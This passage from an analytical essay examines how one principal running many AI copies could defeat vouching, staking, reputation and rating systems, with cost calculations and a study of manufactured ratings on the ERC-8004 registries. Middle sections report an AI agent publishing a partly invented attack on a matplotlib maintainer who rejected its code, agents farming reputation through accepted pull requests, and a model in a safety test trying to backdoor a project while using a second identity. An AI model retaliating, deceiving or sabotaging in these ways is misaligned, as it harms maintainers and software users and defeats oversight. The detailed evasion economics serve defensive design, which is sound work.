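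Each vouch also needs its own stake. If one $400 stake covered ten vouches, the network would catch at least one of ten fakes 97% of the time. The attacker would lose an average of $389, but the ten fakes would have earned $1,200.

The stake has to stay locked for as long as the network might still discover the fraud. Proof of Humanity returns an applicant's deposit soon after the three-and-a-half-day challenge period. If the deposit were $400, a principal with $4,000 could register ten copies, get the money back and register ten more, reaching about 1,000 in a year. The actual deposit does not depend on what an identity is worth. *The way forward for Proof Of Humanity* explains that much of it covers the transaction costs of challengers and jurors, so moving to a cheaper blockchain would lower it.

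A recurring fee avoids the problem of returned deposits. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that a recurring fee can make an attacker's costs rise in proportion to the number of identities, while a one-time fee adds only a constant cost. But a fee works against copies only if honest members get more from membership than a copy does. If everyone receives $10 a month, a monthly fee of $10 makes fakes unprofitable but also leaves honest members with nothing.

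Large stakes also discourage honest people from vouching, since they usually earn nothing for it. If 2% of the identities they vouch for are fake, and the network catches 30% of those, a $400 stake costs them an average of $2.40 per vouch. Many people might accept that average, but somebody with $500 in savings can't safely risk losing $400, so wealthier members would end up deciding who gets in.

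The same happens to votes when each account needs a stake. With a $400 stake, a principal who has $400,000 can back 1,000 accounts. If the network catches 30% of them after the election, the principal loses $120,000 and gets the rest back, so each vote has cost $120. Someone who can't spare $400 can't vote. The stake therefore deters people who value an extra vote at less than $120, but anyone willing to pay more can still buy votes at that price.

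Some schemes offer a partial version of this. Human Passport (2024) lets users raise their "Unique Humanity Score" by locking up digital tokens for a period such as 90 days, as a stake on their own identity or on people they know. They get the tokens back unless the network finds the identity fraudulent. The score then reflects how much money its owner can spare as well as how likely the owner is to be a separate person.

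### Why punishing one copy deters less

Suppose an identity earns $150 instead of $120. With a $400 stake and a 30% risk of detection, cheating yields an average profit of $30. A person running a single fake has a 30% chance of losing $250, and many would decide that an average gain of $30 isn't worth that risk. A principal with 1,000 copies can expect to lose about 300 stakes. If the network catches copies independently of each other, the total profit will be between about $18,000 and $42,000 95% of the time. Because the copies share one fund, the principal can treat the losses that would deter an individual as a predictable expense.

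Losing an account deters copies even less. A person expelled from a network may lose their only vote there, the income it provided and contact with friends. When a network removes one copy out of 1,000, the principal loses 0.1% of its accounts. The other copies can continue the same task and may already have any useful information the removed copy had. Even a copy that could fear removal might accept it if it cared mainly about the group's aim.

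Proof of Humanity penalizes a rejected applicant and the applicant's vouchers, but Kleros describes no penalty for those who vouched for the vouchers. If each AI copy vouches for only one other, a successful challenge removes at most one registered copy along with the applicant. BrightID also penalizes contacts, but a copy that loses five points can recover them by linking to five other copies that already have the badge.

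A network could deter copies more effectively by removing all of a principal's accounts when it penalizes one of them. The principal would then risk losing all access, as a person with one account does, but only if the network could find the other accounts. If it could do that reliably, it would hardly need vouchers to prove uniqueness.

### Paying for confessions

A network can also offer money to anyone who exposes Sybil identities, but such rewards rely on accomplices having separate interests. Suppose five people run a ring of false vouches, and each earns $120 from it. Any one of them would come out $380 ahead by betraying the others for a $500 reward. If five AI copies earn the same amounts for one principal, the principal would lose $600 by exposing them all, so a $500 reward is not enough.

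*Informant* (Margolin and Levine, 2007) uses a reward that works the other way around. A "detective" invites members to name another account and pay a security deposit, then gives the deposit and a reward to the named account. If Blake names Chloe and they are different people, Blake loses the deposit to her. If one principal owns both accounts, it gets the deposit back and keeps the reward.

Margolin and Levine proved that an informant does best to take part only if she is a Sybil attacker who would lose little by being exposed. An auction finds the lowest reward for which such an attacker will reveal herself. The method relies on the informant and the target sharing money, as copies of one principal do. It would not work on copies that had separate money and owed each other nothing, because the informant would lose its deposit.

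The reward has to exceed what the principal loses by confessing. If exposure costs the principal two accounts worth $120 each, the reward must be above $240. A principal who wants to win an election may refuse any reward the network can afford. The rewards could also pay for more fakes. If creating two accounts costs $30, a principal could create them, collect more than $240 for confessing and start again.

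### Vouches for rent

A principal who can't fool people can pay them instead. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) studied Idena, a blockchain network where everyone had to solve puzzles at the same time, every one to three weeks, to prove they were separate people. The puzzles kept bots out from the launch in August 2019 until the study ended in May 2022, but operators began paying people to pass the test and hand over their account keys. At the end of the study, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%.

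About half an hour of puzzles earned people only $2 to $14 per round. Idena had tried to prevent them from selling their accounts by locking up 20% of their earnings. A seller could still withdraw this money, which destroyed the account, so buyers couldn't trust sellers. Renting avoided this problem because the operators could pay people again after each round.

If people rented out vouches at the same prices, the 100,000 attack edges at which SybilLimit fails would cost $200,000 to $1.4 million. The 100 or so human vouches that could let copies match Ğ1's membership would cost $200 to $1,400. These estimates are rough. A vouch takes less work than half an hour of puzzles, but a person may charge more to lie about a stranger than to prove their own existence.

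A stake should raise the price of vouching for an AI copy. Someone who faces a 30% chance of losing $400 should ask for at least $120. But people who don't understand the risk may accept much less. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that better-informed participants on Idena profited by controlling less-informed ones, and in a market for vouches, less-informed people could also end up paying the penalties.

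### Shared lists of trusted contributors

Hashimoto's Vouch keeps AI copies from admitting other copies. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, only people who can change a project's code may vouch or denounce, and the people they vouch for can't vouch for others. Each copy therefore needs its own vouch from a human. A later release, which Hashimoto announced under the name mitchellh, also lets projects keep a separate list of people allowed to vouch. The approach is practical when a few maintainers can look at every newcomer, but it would be difficult in a network of millions.

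A vouch is easy to get. In Hashimoto's projects, newcomers only have to introduce themselves and say how they would like to contribute, and a language model can write such an introduction in seconds. Hashimoto mainly wants to stop people from submitting careless work in passing, and somebody still has to review all code before a project accepts it. A vouch is a claim about conduct, and the software has no rule against one principal running ten useful accounts. The system also offers little protection against an attacker who contributes good code for years before inserting something harmful.

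Projects can configure Vouch to read each other's lists, so that somebody trusted in one project is automatically trusted in others. This saves work for honest contributors, but it lets copies look for the least careful project. Suppose 50 projects each mistakenly vouch for 1% of the copies that apply, and their mistakes are independent. If a thousand copies apply to one project, it vouches for ten of them. If they apply to all 50, about 395 are vouched for by at least one project. Those 395 are then trusted everywhere if every project accepts all the others' lists.

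A developer writing as rosslazer, in *Show HN*, has built an index that collects Vouch lists from across GitHub and gives each user a score. Vouches count for more if they come from projects that many GitHub users have starred. The developer plans to let projects approve contributors automatically based on these scores. A principal could exploit this by having its copies' accounts star a project it owns, then using that project to vouch for them. Requiring vouches from several projects with different maintainers would make this attack harder.

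### False accusations

Most of these schemes also let members report others, which gives copies a way to attack people. On BrightID, a copy could persuade Chloe to mark it as "already known" and could then mark her as suspicious. She would lose five points, and anyone who had marked her as known would lose one.

Proof of Humanity's penalties for members who vouch create a similar opportunity. A copy could persuade an honest member to vouch for it, and a second copy could then challenge the first and prove that the first was fake. The court would remove the honest member for vouching. The principal would lose the first copy's deposit, but part of it would go toward the challenger's costs and so return to the principal.

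Some members of the register have vouched for applicants in order to expose them to a challenge, since an application can't be challenged until someone vouches for it. The proposal *HIP-58* counted 57 members who had vouched for more profiles that were challenged than profiles that were valid. An applicant can lose the deposit for a mistake as small as showing the wrong account address in the video.

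An AI agent's attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 shows how an accusation can work outside the formal rules. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to the code, and Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. Shambaugh reports in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent then researched the maintainer's past contributions and personal information online and published an article, with some invented details, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy.

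Shambaugh thought that probably nobody had told the agent to do this. The agent's operator later came forward, which made it less clear that the agent had acted on its own. Either way, the agent targeted someone who decided which contributions to accept. Shambaugh worried that other AI systems might find the article, for example when screening job applications, and take it as fact.

In this case, one agent posted under one name. If 50 copies had made similar complaints under different names on one principal's instructions, readers might have taken them for independent witnesses. A network that shares denunciations automatically would increase the harm, because one project that believed the complaints could lead many others to block the person.

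A network can charge people for false accusations. Proof of Humanity requires a deposit from anyone who asks it to remove a registered member. It could also expel accusers whose claims the court rejects. This would discourage a principal from attacking ordinary members at random, since it would lose an account each time an accusation failed. But a principal might sacrifice twenty copies to remove one maintainer or seed account, which matters far more than a disposable copy. An accusation against either therefore needs evidence that people can check, however many accounts repeat it.

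### Vouching in person

Under Ğ1's license, members should certify only people they know well. *G1 monetary license v0.2.9* defines this as being able to reach the person in several ways and knowing others who know them equally well. Under an older version from Duniter, members should meet the person or check their identity remotely through several channels. An AI copy could pass the remote check by answering email, chat messages and phone calls, and other copies could pose as people who know it well.

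Requiring a physical meeting would force the principal to find a person to stand in for each early copy. Suppose the principal pays someone $50 to attend a local meeting, where five members certify the stand-in under an invented name. The principal has then spent $50 on an identity worth $120 a year, and the same stand-in can go to another town the following week under another name. If everyone had to attend gatherings held at the same time, four times a year, the principal would need a different stand-in for each copy and would pay each one $200 a year, which is more than the identity is worth. The protection comes mostly from holding the gatherings at the same time and repeating them.

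Even so, once 15 people have met stand-ins for the first five copies, those copies can falsely claim to have met a sixth. Keyring, which Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab launched in April 2026, partly addresses this. It lets a witness, such as an event host, confirm that two people exchanged credentials in its presence. The witness sees no private information and confirms only the exchange, so the same person could return with another phone and name. The network also needs to trust the host, since a principal could organize its own events.

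In-person vouching can include people whom official identity checks exclude. Duniter cites homeless people and people without state documents as reasons not to rely on government identification. But in-person vouching excludes people who live far from other members, are too ill to travel or can't safely show their faces. Kleros acknowledges that Proof of Humanity's video requirement also currently excludes people who can't speak or whose religion forbids them to show their face.

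It also excludes every AI system, including one that has a single account and uses it honestly. That may suit a register meant only for humans, but a marketplace or software project that accepts AI agents needs another way to decide which of them to trust.

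## Trust built up over time

Marketplaces and software projects that accept AI agents can look at how an account has behaved, though they can't rely on meetings in person. Many give more freedom to accounts that are old, active and well rated, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that this disadvantage is hard to avoid when anyone can take a new name.

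### Why newcomers pay dues

If new names are easy to get, someone with a bad reputation can start again under another one. Friedman and Resnick mention a woman who invented illnesses and troubles to win sympathy in an online support group. After the members exposed her, she joined other groups and did the same. Because bans have so little effect, members grow suspicious of all newcomers, including those who have done nothing wrong.

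In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Some players leave after every round and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but a cheater can return under a new name and look like any other newcomer.

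Established players can discourage this by making newcomers pay dues: the newcomer cooperates, and the established player sometimes cheats. Suppose 10% of players leave each round, and established players cheat newcomers with probability *q*. An established player who cheats another gains 1 immediately. If they stay for the next round, they return as a newcomer. Nine times out of ten their partner is then an established player, and dues cost them 2 with probability *q*. In the remaining case, they meet another newcomer and miss the chance to collect 1 in dues. The expected cost of cheating is therefore

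0.9 × (0.9 × 2*q* + 0.1 × *q*) = 1.71*q*,

which exceeds the gain once *q* is above 0.585.

Each player loses about half a point to these dues over an average stay of ten rounds, in which full cooperation would earn ten points. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes. They also found dues in practice. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods, and when two people traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send their card first.

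An entry fee would let everyone trust newcomers, but it works badly if some players are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick consider a group where a dollar matters 100 times as much to the poor players as to the rich ones. If a dollar is worth one point to a poor player, the fee in their model would have to exceed $111 to stop the rich from cheating and paying again. The poor can expect to earn at most ten points, so they would not pay more than $10.

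### Many histories at once

A person who wants a hundred well-rated accounts has to build their records one after another, while a hundred copies of an AI system can build them at the same time. If the dues for a new account are money or labor, the principal still has to supply them for each of the hundred accounts. If the dues are a waiting period, all hundred accounts can complete it at once. A person could always open a hundred accounts and leave them idle, which is one reason to check activity as well as age, but AI copies can also keep the accounts active.

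Building a good record may cost the principal nothing extra, since a copy that sells translations earns money and good ratings from the same jobs. The principal can also keep established accounts in reserve. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a cheat has to return as a newcomer, but a principal with 1,000 established accounts could sacrifice one a day for almost three years, each time switching to another with an equally good reputation. Dues prevent this only if establishing an account costs more than one fraud brings in.

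Copying an agent after it has earned trust raises a different problem. Suppose an AI bookkeeper has kept accurate accounts for 200 clients over three years, and its principal then makes 50 copies of it. Each copy remembers all 200 clients and has the skills that satisfied them. Whether each copy should also inherit the original's track record depends on what that record is used for.

The record is equally good evidence of every copy's skill, at least at first. But Friedman and Resnick were interested in reputation as a reason to behave well, and a duplicated record gives a much weaker reason. If each of the 51 bookkeepers has its own copy of the record, one that steals from a client ruins only its own, and the principal still has 50 bookkeepers with clean records. If they share a single record, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest closely related instances might, one theft damages the reputation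 of all 51, which gives the principal a stronger reason to prevent fraud.

A shared record also keeps the amount at risk from growing. If three years of good work have earned the bookkeeper a credit limit of $10,000, separate records would let the group borrow $510,000, although nobody has ever trusted it with more than $10,000. A shared record keeps the whole group's limit at $10,000. A copy might reasonably object to starting as a newcomer when it remembers doing the work. It might also object to a shared record, which makes it answer for what other copies did after they separated.

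A track record may also not reflect the skills of the agent now using it. In the ERC-8004 registries, which list AI agents and their ratings on public blockchains, each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation without the agent that earned it. A principal can do something similar on almost any site by replacing the model behind an established account.

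### The xz backdoor

The best-known case of someone building trust in order to abuse it is that of xz Utils, a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux. As far as anyone knows, the case involved no AI. For years, a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained the tools almost alone. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. In 2022, several accounts with almost no other presence online complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed for another maintainer. Collin gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, including the right to publish releases.

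In early 2024, Jia Tan published two releases containing a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. The releases had not yet reached most Linux users. Nobody has publicly identified who was behind Jia Tan or the accounts that complained.

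Jia Tan's record consisted mostly of real work over more than two years, so a check of past conduct would have found little wrong. The other accounts made it look as if many users wanted a new maintainer, though they did not formally vouch for Jia Tan. A suspicious reader could have noticed that these accounts had thin records. A principal with enough AI copies could give every supporter a convincing history and run the same campaign in a hundred projects at once. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in a 2026 safety test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to put a backdoor into a real project and used a second identity to support its own work.

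### AI agents with accepted code

An AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun opened an account on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, on February 1, 2026. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that within two weeks the agent had sent 103 pull requests, or proposed code changes, to 95 projects. Maintainers accepted several of them, some in major projects. The agent then emailed maintainers to offer its services for pay and cited the accepted code as proof of its competence.

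Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for the security company Socket, received one of these emails. The agent described itself as autonomous and claimed at least six accepted pull requests in OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that Socket called this "reputation farming" and warned that it could prepare the way for attacks on important software. The worry is what somebody could later do with such a record, even if all the accepted changes were useful.

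Maintainers also learn little from accepted code about who runs the agent that wrote it. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer, came forward only after the maintainer wrote about the attack on The Shamblog. Any maintainer who judged either agent by its code alone would have been trusting an unknown operator.

People also use AI to build such records for themselves. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, calls successful contributions "a kind of currency" because recruiters look at them. Someone can ask a model to list interesting projects, find faults in them and submit fixes, without ever using the software. Neil also describes a contributor who had done almost nothing on GitHub from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier. That account would easily have passed a check based on account age.

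AI-written code is now too common to be a warning sign in itself. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the share of pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to over 40% in September, when there were 110 million of them. Fedora, a version of Linux, already had rules on disclosing AI use when it had trouble with an AI agent in 2026. LinuxSecurity points out that a policy can't verify that a human reviewed the agent's suggestions.

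GitHub has responded with limits that depend on an account's history, described in Chiang's *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026). Since June 2026, a project can cap how many pull requests an outsider has open at once. Since October, it can automatically exempt accounts above a certain age or with a certain number of accepted pull requests in that project. An age requirement hardly slows copies down, because they can all wait at the same time. Requiring five accepted pull requests is stricter, since a hundred copies would need 500, but the project's maintainers would have to review all 500, so much of the work would fall on them.

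### The ERC-8004 registries

Ratings for AI agents were even easier to manufacture than code contributions. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the ERC-8004 registries on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from their launches in late January and early February 2026 until May 13. During that time, owners registered 173,473 agents, and reviewers left 155,300 ratings.

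Most of the registered agents were placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of the identities, and 1% of the wallets (accounts on the blockchain) owned 58.5% of them. Such concentration does not always mean that one actor runs all the identities. For example, the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses.

The registries' one rule against self-promotion forbids owners and operators from rating their own agents. The rule checks only wallet addresses, so an owner can get around it by opening another wallet. Reviewers do not have to show that they have used the agent they rate, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each chain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made even one payment of the kind agents usually accept.

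Xiong and colleagues looked for coordination by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first coins. A new wallet needs coins to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to fund it. If one wallet first funded two reviewers, or funded a wallet that then funded a third, the researchers put all of them in the same group. They combined groups when the same address appeared on more than one chain, and they ignored funding from automated contracts.

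| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
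| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain is only 45 wallets, but they supplied nearly all the ratings there.

Wallets with the same funder can have different owners. A platform that gives new users their first coins would link thousands of strangers, and the Nookplot case shows that platforms do handle identities for other people. Xiong and colleagues therefore call the groups "candidate" campaigns. The groups' behavior adds evidence of shared control. Members of the largest groups rated long series of agents with similar scores and the same labels, which looks more like a program than independent customers. The method can also miss coordination if a principal funds every wallet from a different source. It doesn't show whether AI agents or simple scripts wrote the ratings.

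Among agents with at least one other rating, removing the flagged ratings lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by nine on BNB Smart Chain. Some groups may have wanted to make the registries look busy, or to build up their own wallets' histories as reviewers, more than to promote particular agents.

Changing a score is cheap because the registries simply average the ratings. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, and an attacker wants to raise the average to *τ* using ratings of 100. The attacker needs

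*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*)

ratings, rounded up. With four ratings that average 88, one more rating of 100 lifts the average above 90. With 20 ratings that average 80, the attacker needs 20 more, which would cost about five cents on Base. In practice, one rating was enough for the typical agent on all three chains.

The registries also accept numbers far outside the 0 to 100 range. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its score to zero. Using the median instead of the average would prevent this, because an attacker would then need about as many ratings as the agent already has. But rated agents on Base had an average of only 4.3 ratings, so submitting that many would cost little more than a cent.

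The typical agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of changing its score. Manipulation is therefore profitable in principle, but the sums are tiny, and the study did not examine whether false ratings had led anyone to lose money. The incentive to manipulate ratings will grow if agents start handling larger payments while ratings stay this cheap.

### New names and new friends

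The passage of time can also help attackers. SybilLimit and similar graph defenses restrict how many Sybil identities a network accepts at any one moment. *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2015) found that an attacker can get around several of these restrictions by replacing identities and friendships over time.

SybilLimit lets participants replace the keys they have registered. An attacker with enough attack edges for 800 Sybil identities can register 800, have them vote, remove them and register 800 more. The attacker never has more than 800 at once, but after ten rounds has cast 8,000 votes. Banning the identities doesn't help, because each ban makes room for a new one.

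Replacing identities also defeats SybilLimit's cap on how many suspects each last link can admit, because the cap rises with the average number admitted so far. Each new batch of Sybil identities gets in through last links in the honest region and raises that average, even if the previous batch has gone, so the stray links can admit more Sybil identities too. Liu and colleagues tested this on a network of 46,952 Facebook users, with ten malicious accounts and 80 attack edges. The number of Sybil identities the verifier would accept at once rose with every round of the attack.

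The attack needs roughly *n*/(*wr*) attack edges, where *n* is the number of people in the network, *r* is the number of routes and *w* is the number of steps in each route. For the earlier network of a million people, with 10,000 routes of ten steps, that is about ten attack edges, compared with the 100,000 at which SybilLimit otherwise fails. Counting only identities that still exist would probably fix the cap, but each verifier would have to keep checking which identities still exist.

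Friendships can change too. Liu and colleagues imagine an attacker who spends a fixed sum each month on keeping up friendships, so the number of attack edges never rises. After each round of detection, the attacker keeps the friendships of the fakes that survived and replaces the others. The attacker thus learns which positions in the graph are safe and gradually moves the attack edges closer to the seeds. In a simulation with 1,000 honest accounts, 1,000 fakes and 100 attack edges, a defense called SybilInfer made more and more errors over ten rounds, even though half of the honest users never accepted a fake as a friend. SybilRank has the same weakness because its trust also starts at the seeds.

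The damage lasts longest when the attacker keeps something after a friendship ends. In Persea, a storage network, each member gives part of its address range to the people it invites and can't take it back if the friendship ends. An attacker who keeps 1,000 friendships at a time and replaces them all every month would collect 12,000 pieces of address range in a year. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, with 2,000 attack edges, file searches failed more and more often as the attacker changed friends.

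In 2015, keeping up a friendship meant paying people or running what Liu and colleagues called "intelligent chatbots". AI copies make this much cheaper. They can also leave a friendship without attracting attention, since people often lose touch with online friends.

### Good at one task, trusted with another

Even an accurate record can mislead if a system applies it to the wrong task. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies platforms that send each job to the AI agent with the best record. A single overall score wastes information because agents have different strengths. Among 14 agents on AppWorld, a set of test tasks in everyday apps, different agents were best at phone tasks, payments and music.

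A separate score for each skill would use this information, but an agent may have tried a particular skill only a few times. Xia and Wang therefore consider scores that borrow evidence from related skills. An attempt at the skill itself has a weight of 1, and an attempt at a related one has a smaller weight, β. The score is

(weighted number of successes) / (weighted number of attempts).

Suppose Blake's agent has completed nine of ten payments and has no other record, so its score for payments is 0.9. Malory's agent has never made a payment but has completed one easy music task. Its score for payments is β/β, or 1, so the platform sends it the next payment. Making β smaller doesn't help because β cancels out, and neither does limiting how many easy tasks count, since one is enough.

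Xia and Wang measured the damage by comparing the true ability of the chosen agents with that of the best available. The average shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result. A screening test had rated this group of agents as well suited to having a separate score for each skill. The attacker never lies, so checking its past results more carefully would not expose it.

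One defense is to borrow no evidence for an agent that has never tried the skill itself. Xia and Wang found that this limits the attack but doesn't end it. Suppose Malory's agent tries one payment and fails, but has completed 100 music tasks. If β is 0.1, the music tasks count as ten successes, and its score for payments is 10/11, or 0.91, so it still outranks Blake's agent. A limit on borrowed evidence does help here, because if the music tasks could count as no more than one success, the score would fall to 0.5.

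The xz attack followed the same pattern. Jia Tan's years of good patches showed an ability to write code, but Collin had to use them to judge whether to trust Jia Tan with releases. AI copies can build up this kind of record in bulk, because any number of them can do small, easy jobs honestly while they wait for a valuable one.

### Repairing the record

If old ratings expire, a principal has to keep every reserve account active. If each account needs ten new jobs a year, 1,000 accounts need 10,000 jobs. This deters someone who leaves accounts idle, but not a principal whose copies earn money from the jobs. Privileges that depend on a friendship, such as Persea's address space, should end when the friendship does. Fixing the list of voters before an election would stop an attacker from replacing its identities during the vote.

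If bad ratings expire after a year, a cheat can use other accounts until then. But keeping them forever achieves little where new names are free, since anyone can abandon an account that other people trust less than a newcomer's. This follows from Friedman and Resnick's argument that a bad record can hurt its owner no more than starting again under a new name would.

Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting ratings only from reviewers who can show a payment or a completed task. Copies could meet this requirement by paying each other, and their principal would lose only the fee. At 1.7 cents per payment, as in Anduin's market, a false rating on Base would cost about two cents instead of 0.27 cents. Giving larger payments more weight would not help much, because the copies could pass the same $100 back and forth. A payment is good evidence only if it comes from someone independent of the seller,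 which is why Zhang and colleagues built AgentValve around links from honest buyers.

Limiting what a good track record lets a contributor do would have helped more against the xz backdoor. A project can let a trusted contributor change code but require a second maintainer to approve each release. Chiang argues that restrictions on newcomers mainly reduce the number of submissions, while serious attacks usually come through people or accounts that a project already trusts. Chiang thinks projects lack enough reviewers and careful control of permissions. Automated tests can do some of the reviewing. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, nobody has to look at a proposed change until it has passed 200 automated jobs, though a well-hidden backdoor might pass all of them.

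Copies weaken these limits because the second maintainer may be another copy with the same principal, in which case both would approve the same malicious release. Each copy also has its own limit, and these add up, as in the bookkeeper example, so a limit has to cover the whole group.

That is the main reason to attach the record to the principal instead of to each copy. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each principal's influence, either by grouping wallets with the same funder or by requiring proof of identity. All of a principal's copies would then share one record.

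Friedman and Resnick described a way to do this without making people reveal who they are. A trusted office gives each person one certificate per community, called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, puts it in an envelope lined with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The office checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the office's signature onto the letter. The applicant can then show the signed pseudonym to others, but the office never learns what it is. Encryption can do the same electronically.

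People could still join without a certificate, but other members would have little reason to trust them. Newcomers with certificates would not have to pay dues, because a cheat could not get a second certificate. For AI agents, the office could give each principal one certificate that covers all its copies. It would then have to decide who counts as a principal. If every company qualifies, someone can register a hundred companies. If only people qualify, a principal can hire others to apply, as operators on Idena paid people to pass its tests.

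A shared record also gives large operators an advantage. A company whose agents complete 10,000 jobs a day would soon have a history that no independent agent could match, and a few hundred bad jobs would hardly lower its average. A marketplace could set each principal's limit based on both the largest loss the principal could cover and the number of jobs it has completed. This would also limit the damage from an attacker with a single certificate who behaves honestly for three years and then commits one large fraud.
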